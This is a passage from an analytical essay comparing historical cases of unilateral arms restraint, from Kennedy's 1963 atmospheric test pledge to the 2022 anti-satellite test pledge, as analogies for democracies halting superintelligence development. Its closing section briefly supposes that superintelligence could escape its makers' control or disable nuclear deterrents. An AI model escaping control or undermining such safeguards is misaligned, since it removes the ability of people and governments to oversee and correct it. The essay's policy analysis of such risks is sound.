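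The Soviet armed forces lost time on new warheads, and some of their leaders complained. But both countries already had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads, so two dozen tests could not give the United States a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union carried out more than 20 tests in the rest of 1987 and soon resumed its usual work.

The halt did make verification easier. In the summer of 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists from a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site. The Soviet government had refused inspections for decades, and now it was letting foreigners monitor one of its most secret places. This weakened Reagan's argument about verification, but not his argument that the United States needed the tests.

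The objection to the taboo depends on the claim that public pressure would restrain a democracy more than its rival. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding most nuclear tests if the Soviet Union continued its own halt in testing, but it dropped the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. Gorbachev could stop Soviet tests without a vote and overrule his generals, but he used that power only to give up tests the Soviet Union could do without for a while.

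## Past cases in which restraint was returned or cost little

### Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests, 1963

Gorbachev's halt did not persuade Reagan, but a smaller American offer in 1963 had brought a quick response from Moscow. On 10 June, Kennedy (1963) declared in *American University Commencement* that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so".

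Kennedy's pledge to stop atmospheric tests would have ended if any other country had conducted one. The United States kept testing underground, and Kennedy did not cancel any atmospheric tests, because the last American series had ended in November 1962. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) describes the pledge as a halt to all nuclear testing, which overstates what the United States gave up.

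Soviet leaders had some warning of the speech because Kennedy's staff had consulted them informally. They stopped jamming American radio so that Soviet citizens could hear it, and the main newspapers printed it in full. Five days later, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, though he already preferred missiles and may have given up little. By 20 June the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline for use in a crisis. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy’s Strategy of Peace Speech*, they and Britain agreed on 25 July on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space.

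The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to check them. Earlier that year the United States had asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union had offered three at most. Both governments also faced pressure at home to keep testing, which Burr and Montford (2003) say shaped the treaty. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but the arms race continued. After the treaty, the United States tested only underground, but it carried out roughly twice as many nuclear tests as it had before.

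Each side then announced unverified cuts in its production of nuclear material for weapons, its military budget and its front-line troops in Central Europe. Bunn writes that officials discussed each step informally beforehand but did not negotiate it in detail. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the episode as a test of Osgood's idea that announced concessions can reverse an arms race. He reasoned that if mistrust was preventing agreements both sides wanted, gestures that sacrificed little militarily should bring gestures in return and then make serious negotiation easier. The record fitted this prediction. In one exchange, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending UN observers to Yemen, and the United States stopped opposing full status for Hungary's UN delegation.

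In a passage that the Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, Etzioni adds that the Soviet Union began to offer its own initiatives, so Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood. By the autumn the Kennedy administration was slowing down because it thought public hopes were too high, West Germany was objecting, and an election year was approaching. On this reading, the experiment ended because it brought more Soviet cooperation than the American government was ready to return.

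It is less clear that Kennedy's speech caused the cooperation. The New York Review of Books credits the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race. Khrushchev had also agreed to the Moscow talks before the speech. We can't know what would have happened without it, so Etzioni's evidence fits both Osgood's theory and the possibility that two frightened governments already wanted a deal.

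Kennedy may not have been deliberately testing Osgood's strategy. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bundy, his national security adviser, said he had not heard of the strategy until the 1980s and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech.

The United States gave up almost nothing by making the pledge. It could keep improving its warheads underground, and its aircraft could detect the radioactive dust from a Soviet atmospheric test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the country stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. It had failed to stay ready during the earlier moratorium, which collapsed in 1961.

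### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–1992

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union began to break up, with thousands of tactical nuclear weapons spread across its republics and fleet. These short-range weapons, such as artillery shells, mines and torpedoes, were small, and ordinary military units held many of them, so the American and Soviet governments worried that some would be lost or stolen.

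On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced a set of American nuclear cuts and asked the Soviet Union to make similar ones, without waiting for a new treaty. The previous treaty on long-range nuclear weapons had taken nine years to negotiate.

| | On land | At sea | In the air and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, September 1991 | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Remove all tactical weapons from ships and attack submarines, and destroy many of them | Take strategic bombers off alert |
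| Gorbachev, October 1991 | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and mines | Remove all tactical weapons from ships and most submarines, and destroy some of them | Take strategic bombers off alert, and stop nuclear tests for a year |
| Yeltsin, January 1992 | Repeat Gorbachev's promise for Russia | Destroy a third of the sea-based tactical weapons | Destroy half of the tactical weapons for aircraft and half of the air-defence warheads |

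Gorbachev replied to Bush within eight days. By May 1992 Russia had moved the tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics to its own territory. Bunn calls the initiatives the fastest nuclear arms reductions ever.

Both leaders wanted these weapons under firmer control, which helps explain the speed. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that states often act alone when a danger leaves no time for long negotiations. Soviet weakness mattered too, but *Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions* (Baglione, 1997) argues that neither the collapse of Soviet power nor domestic politics is a sufficient explanation on its own.

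The two countries gained speed by giving up verification. Corin explains in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the promises were politically but not legally binding, and that neither country could check what the other did. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) adds that the two never agreed on standards for carrying out the promises. A government could therefore move warheads into a depot and count them as withdrawn, and the other could not know how many were later destroyed.

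The United States and Russia have argued about the results for more than 20 years. In 2004 an American official said Russia had not fully kept its promises on ground-based weapons, and the Russian foreign ministry replied that the promises were goodwill gestures, not obligations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) quotes a 2018 official American review that lists the initiatives among the commitments Russia was rejecting or avoiding. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, said Moscow had ignored the cuts, according to The Washington Times (2026).

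That claim is too strong if applied to the whole Russian arsenal. Estimates of the Soviet stock of tactical weapons in 1991 range from about 12,000 to more than 20,000, and American officials now put Russia's at 1,000 to 2,000. Russia clearly retired most of them, though some would have worn out anyway. The dispute is over whether it destroyed every type it promised to destroy.

Russia kept many more tactical nuclear weapons than the United States, which has about 200. DiNanno called this an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The United States could not quickly close the gap, because it finished destroying its nuclear artillery shells in 2003 and the navy does not expect a new nuclear cruise missile until the 2030s.

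But the United States had little use for most of what it gave up. Its nuclear shells in West Germany could have hit only East Germany and its neighbours, but by the autumn of 1991 Germany was united and the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved. The United States also kept thousands of long-range warheads, which could deter a short-range nuclear attack.

### The anti-satellite pledge, 2022

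On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from the Earth's surface and hit a satellite. No international law forbids such tests, and the Carnegie Endowment (2022) reported that the United States was the first country to renounce them. Five months earlier Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, and astronauts on the International Space Station had to shelter from the debris.

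The main reason to stop destructive anti-satellite tests is that the debris can hit any country's satellites, including those of the country that carried out the test. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022), 16 destructive tests of all kinds since 1968 had produced more than 6,300 pieces of debris. China's January 2007 test alone made over 3,500 pieces large enough to track, and more than 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

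Unlike Kennedy, the American government made its pledge regardless of what others did, hoping to create a norm. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution against the tests by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions, according to SpaceNews (2023). By 2025, 37 other countries had made the same commitment.

None of those 37 had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile. Besides the United States, only Russia, China and India had done so, and none of them joined. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Russian and Chinese diplomats complained that the United States had given up testing only after it had a working weapon, and that it remained free to build more and use them. Chinese commentators make a similar complaint about relative gains against Amodei's plan.

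In the three years after the pledge, neither Russia nor China destroyed a satellite with a missile. That is weak evidence that the norm influenced them, because such tests are rare. There were sixteen in 54 years, or about one every three and a half years, and at that rate there is about a 40% chance of a three-year gap without any norm. Both countries also have more satellites to protect than they used to.

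The United States gave up little by pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, whatever its rivals did. It had already destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008, and its engineers can still practise by aiming at a point in empty space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that destructive tests add little of military value, and the Defense Department strongly supported giving them up. A Russian or Chinese test would be hard to hide, since several countries' radars track objects in orbit.

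Of the three cases, this one most resembles a taboo that democracies adopt alone. It suggests that one democracy can start a norm that most of the world endorses within months. However, support from countries without such a weapon is weak evidence that the norm will restrain the few that have one.

### What made restraint cheap

The next table adds the five cases in which the rival continued or later resumed. The hydrogen bomb entry relies on York's estimate of what would have happened, because the United States did not hold back.

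| Who held back, and from what | What the rival did | Ahead? | Able to resume quickly? | Could it see cheating? | Another deterrent? | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, some battleships, 1906–08 | Built more | Yes | Fairly, in two to three years | Orders yes, pace of work no | Yes, the rest of its fleet | Part of its margin, until it ordered more |
| United States, the hydrogen bomb (hypothetical) | Would probably have built it | Yes, in atomic bombs | Fairly, in two to three years | Yes, a full test | Yes, atomic bombs | A few months at most |
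| United States, nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Stopped, then resumed | Yes | Underground yes, in the atmosphere no | Large tests yes, preparations no | Yes, its existing warheads | Months of testing |
| United States, biological weapons, 1969 | Signed a ban and cheated | Unclear | No | No, for well over 15 years | Yes, nuclear weapons | Little military strength, some knowledge useful for defence |
| Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Kept testing | About level | Yes | Not applicable, as the US had promised nothing | Yes, its existing warheads | Nearly 19 months of testing |
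| United States, atmospheric tests, 1963 | Stopped too | Yes, in warheads | Yes | Yes | Yes, and underground tests | Almost nothing |
| United States, tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Made large cuts, perhaps not all it promised | In overall strength yes, in tactical weapons no | No | Mostly no | Yes, long-range warheads | Weapons it hardly needed |
| United States, anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Refused to join, but did not test for three years | About level | Yes | Yes | Yes, all its other forces | Almost nothing |

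In all eight cases, the side that held back kept another deterrent and suffered no serious military loss. The deterrent is the most likely explanation. The Soviet Union could not use a stock of anthrax to coerce a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. In Powell's terms, the rival could not turn its gain into force without unacceptable losses.

Whether the rival kept its word made less military difference than one might expect. The Soviet Union honored its promise about atmospheric nuclear tests and broke its promise about biological weapons on a huge scale, yet neither decision changed the balance of power much. The cheating did leave Americans in danger from the diseases.

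Readiness to resume testing explains much of the difference between 1961 and 1963. Both times the United States stopped testing in the atmosphere while it had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, but it funded its laboratories to stay ready only after 1963. Visibility also mattered. Other countries can detect an atmospheric test within days, whereas the Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden until a defector described it.

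Governments gave up the least through restraint when the activity had itself become a burden. Atmospheric nuclear tests put radioactive material into children's milk, anyone might have obtained warheads from a collapsing country, and debris from anti-satellite tests threatens the testing state's own satellites. Each of these gave a government some reason to stop even if its rival did not. By contrast, Britain's battleships were useful, and its naval margin shrank with every ship it did not order.

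A country risks less when its restraint is small and easy to reverse, but such restraint may not persuade a rival to reciprocate. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want reciprocity to choose steps that require sacrifice and are difficult to reverse, because those show real interest in disarmament. Their advice conflicts with Osgood's, whose steps the Belfer Center describes as small and reversible. Keeping the laboratories ready protected the United States after 1963, but a suspicious Soviet general could have seen it as preparation for a breakout. Destroying thousands of warheads was much better evidence of good faith, but the United States could not have reversed that decision for years.

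Timing also seems to matter. Bidgood and Revill recommend acting when both sides are at similar stages of modernizing their weapons. In 1963 both superpowers had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so neither had much to lose by stopping. In 1985 the Soviet Union had finished a series, but the United States was still developing new warheads. That difference may explain the two responses better than Kennedy's or Gorbachev's sincerity.

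In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) examined three attempts at nuclear cooperation in the 1950s and 1960s. He found that cooperation was more likely to last when neither side thought it would change their relative strength, when leaders cared about the distant future, and when cheating was hard to hide. One attempt was President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan of 1955, which would have let each superpower photograph the other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected it within two weeks.

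The plan offered the Americans more new information, because much of what the Soviet Union would have shown was secret, while anyone could buy a map of the United States. McDonnell therefore recommends inspections that are intrusive enough to catch cheating in time but not so intrusive that they amount to spying. That balance would be hard to strike with evaluators inside AI companies, who would have to see valuable secrets to do their job.

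### How far to trust the comparison

Eight cases, one of them hypothetical, are too few to establish a rule. If holding back alone had a 20% chance of ending in serious harm each time, there would still be about a 21% chance that all seven real cases avoided it. The record therefore doesn't rule out a risk large enough to concern any government.

The cases are not a random sample either. Governments usually hold back only when they can do so without serious harm to themselves, and advisers who thought a halt would be ruinous have generally won the argument, as they did with Truman in 1950. The table therefore omits the cases where restraint would have been most dangerous, because no government chose it. This could make restraint look safer than it would be in a contest with higher stakes.

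Historians and political scientists also choose which episodes to study. In a 1988 book, Rose compared six occasions when the United States held back from testing, producing or deploying weapons in the hope of Soviet restraint, and classed some as successes and others as failures. Bidgood and Revill studied three American and Soviet initiatives, and say that so few cases limit how far their findings apply elsewhere.

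When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

After Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, it had no other deterrent and no quick way to get them back. It is uncertain whether keeping them would have protected it, because Russia controlled the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to make the warheads usable. Other governments would also have punished it for keeping them. But Ukraine is the only country here that gave something up and later suffered a catastrophe, which fits the idea that restraint is most dangerous for a state with no other protection.

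The rivals' motives are also uncertain, which weakens these cases as evidence. Khrushchev may have been responding to Kennedy's speech or cutting spending he could not afford. Gorbachev may have trusted Bush, or he may have wanted to get warheads out of republics that were about to leave the Soviet Union. If a rival stopped for its own reasons, the example shows that restraint did no harm, but not that it caused restraint in return.

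People can disagree about whether a state held back at all. After the treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did. NATO rejected the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed some. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich argues that the moratorium, though it later ended, slowed the arms race in Europe for a time. A sceptic could call the moratorium a trick.

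### What a halt on superintelligence would have in common with these cases

The democracies would start ahead, as the side holding back did in most of the cases in the table. But the American lead in 1961 was a stock of warheads, which remained in place while the laboratories were idle, whereas a lead in AI consists mainly of time, which a halt uses up. The United States took almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests, longer than its average lead over Chinese models since 2023. The democracies' advantage in chips would last longer.

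Companies could restart quickly if they kept their chips and staff. This would be physically easier than restoring a test site in the Pacific or a stock of nuclear shells. Public opinion could take longer to change, especially if people had spent years treating superintelligence as wrong in itself, though in 1909 alarmed British voters demanded more battleships than the Admiralty had asked for.

Cheating would be only partly visible. Outsiders could find a very large data centre but might misjudge how fast it was working, as British observers did with German shipyards. Research into better algorithms would be harder to detect, like the Soviet biological weapons programme, because it can take place in ordinary buildings among people doing legitimate work. The United States survived more than 15 years of ignorance about Soviet anthrax, but it could not expect to keep an AI lead of a year or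 so if it missed a secret project for even two years.

A more hopeful similarity is the danger to the developer. If superintelligence is likely to escape its makers' control, a state that builds it endangers itself, as a state does when it fills an orbit with debris. But scientists could measure fallout and debris, so governments did not have to take the harm on trust. The harm from superintelligence is still a forecast, and officials in Washington and Beijing disagree about it. Another difference is that Bush and Kennedy gave up things their armed forces could do without, while Trump and Bessent regard AI as the thing the country most needs to keep.

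China and the United States are also at different stages in developing AI, so they would lose different amounts by stopping. By Bidgood and Revill's reasoning, this makes a matching response less likely than it was in 1963.

None of the weapons in the table could act against its owner's wishes or settle the rivalry at once. After every test, defection or broken promise, the other side still had its nuclear forces and years in which to respond. A democracy that halted work on superintelligence would have the same protection if nuclear weapons could still deter a state that had built it. If superintelligence could disable those weapons, a democracy that held back while its rival built it would be closer to Ukraine's position than to that of any country in the table.
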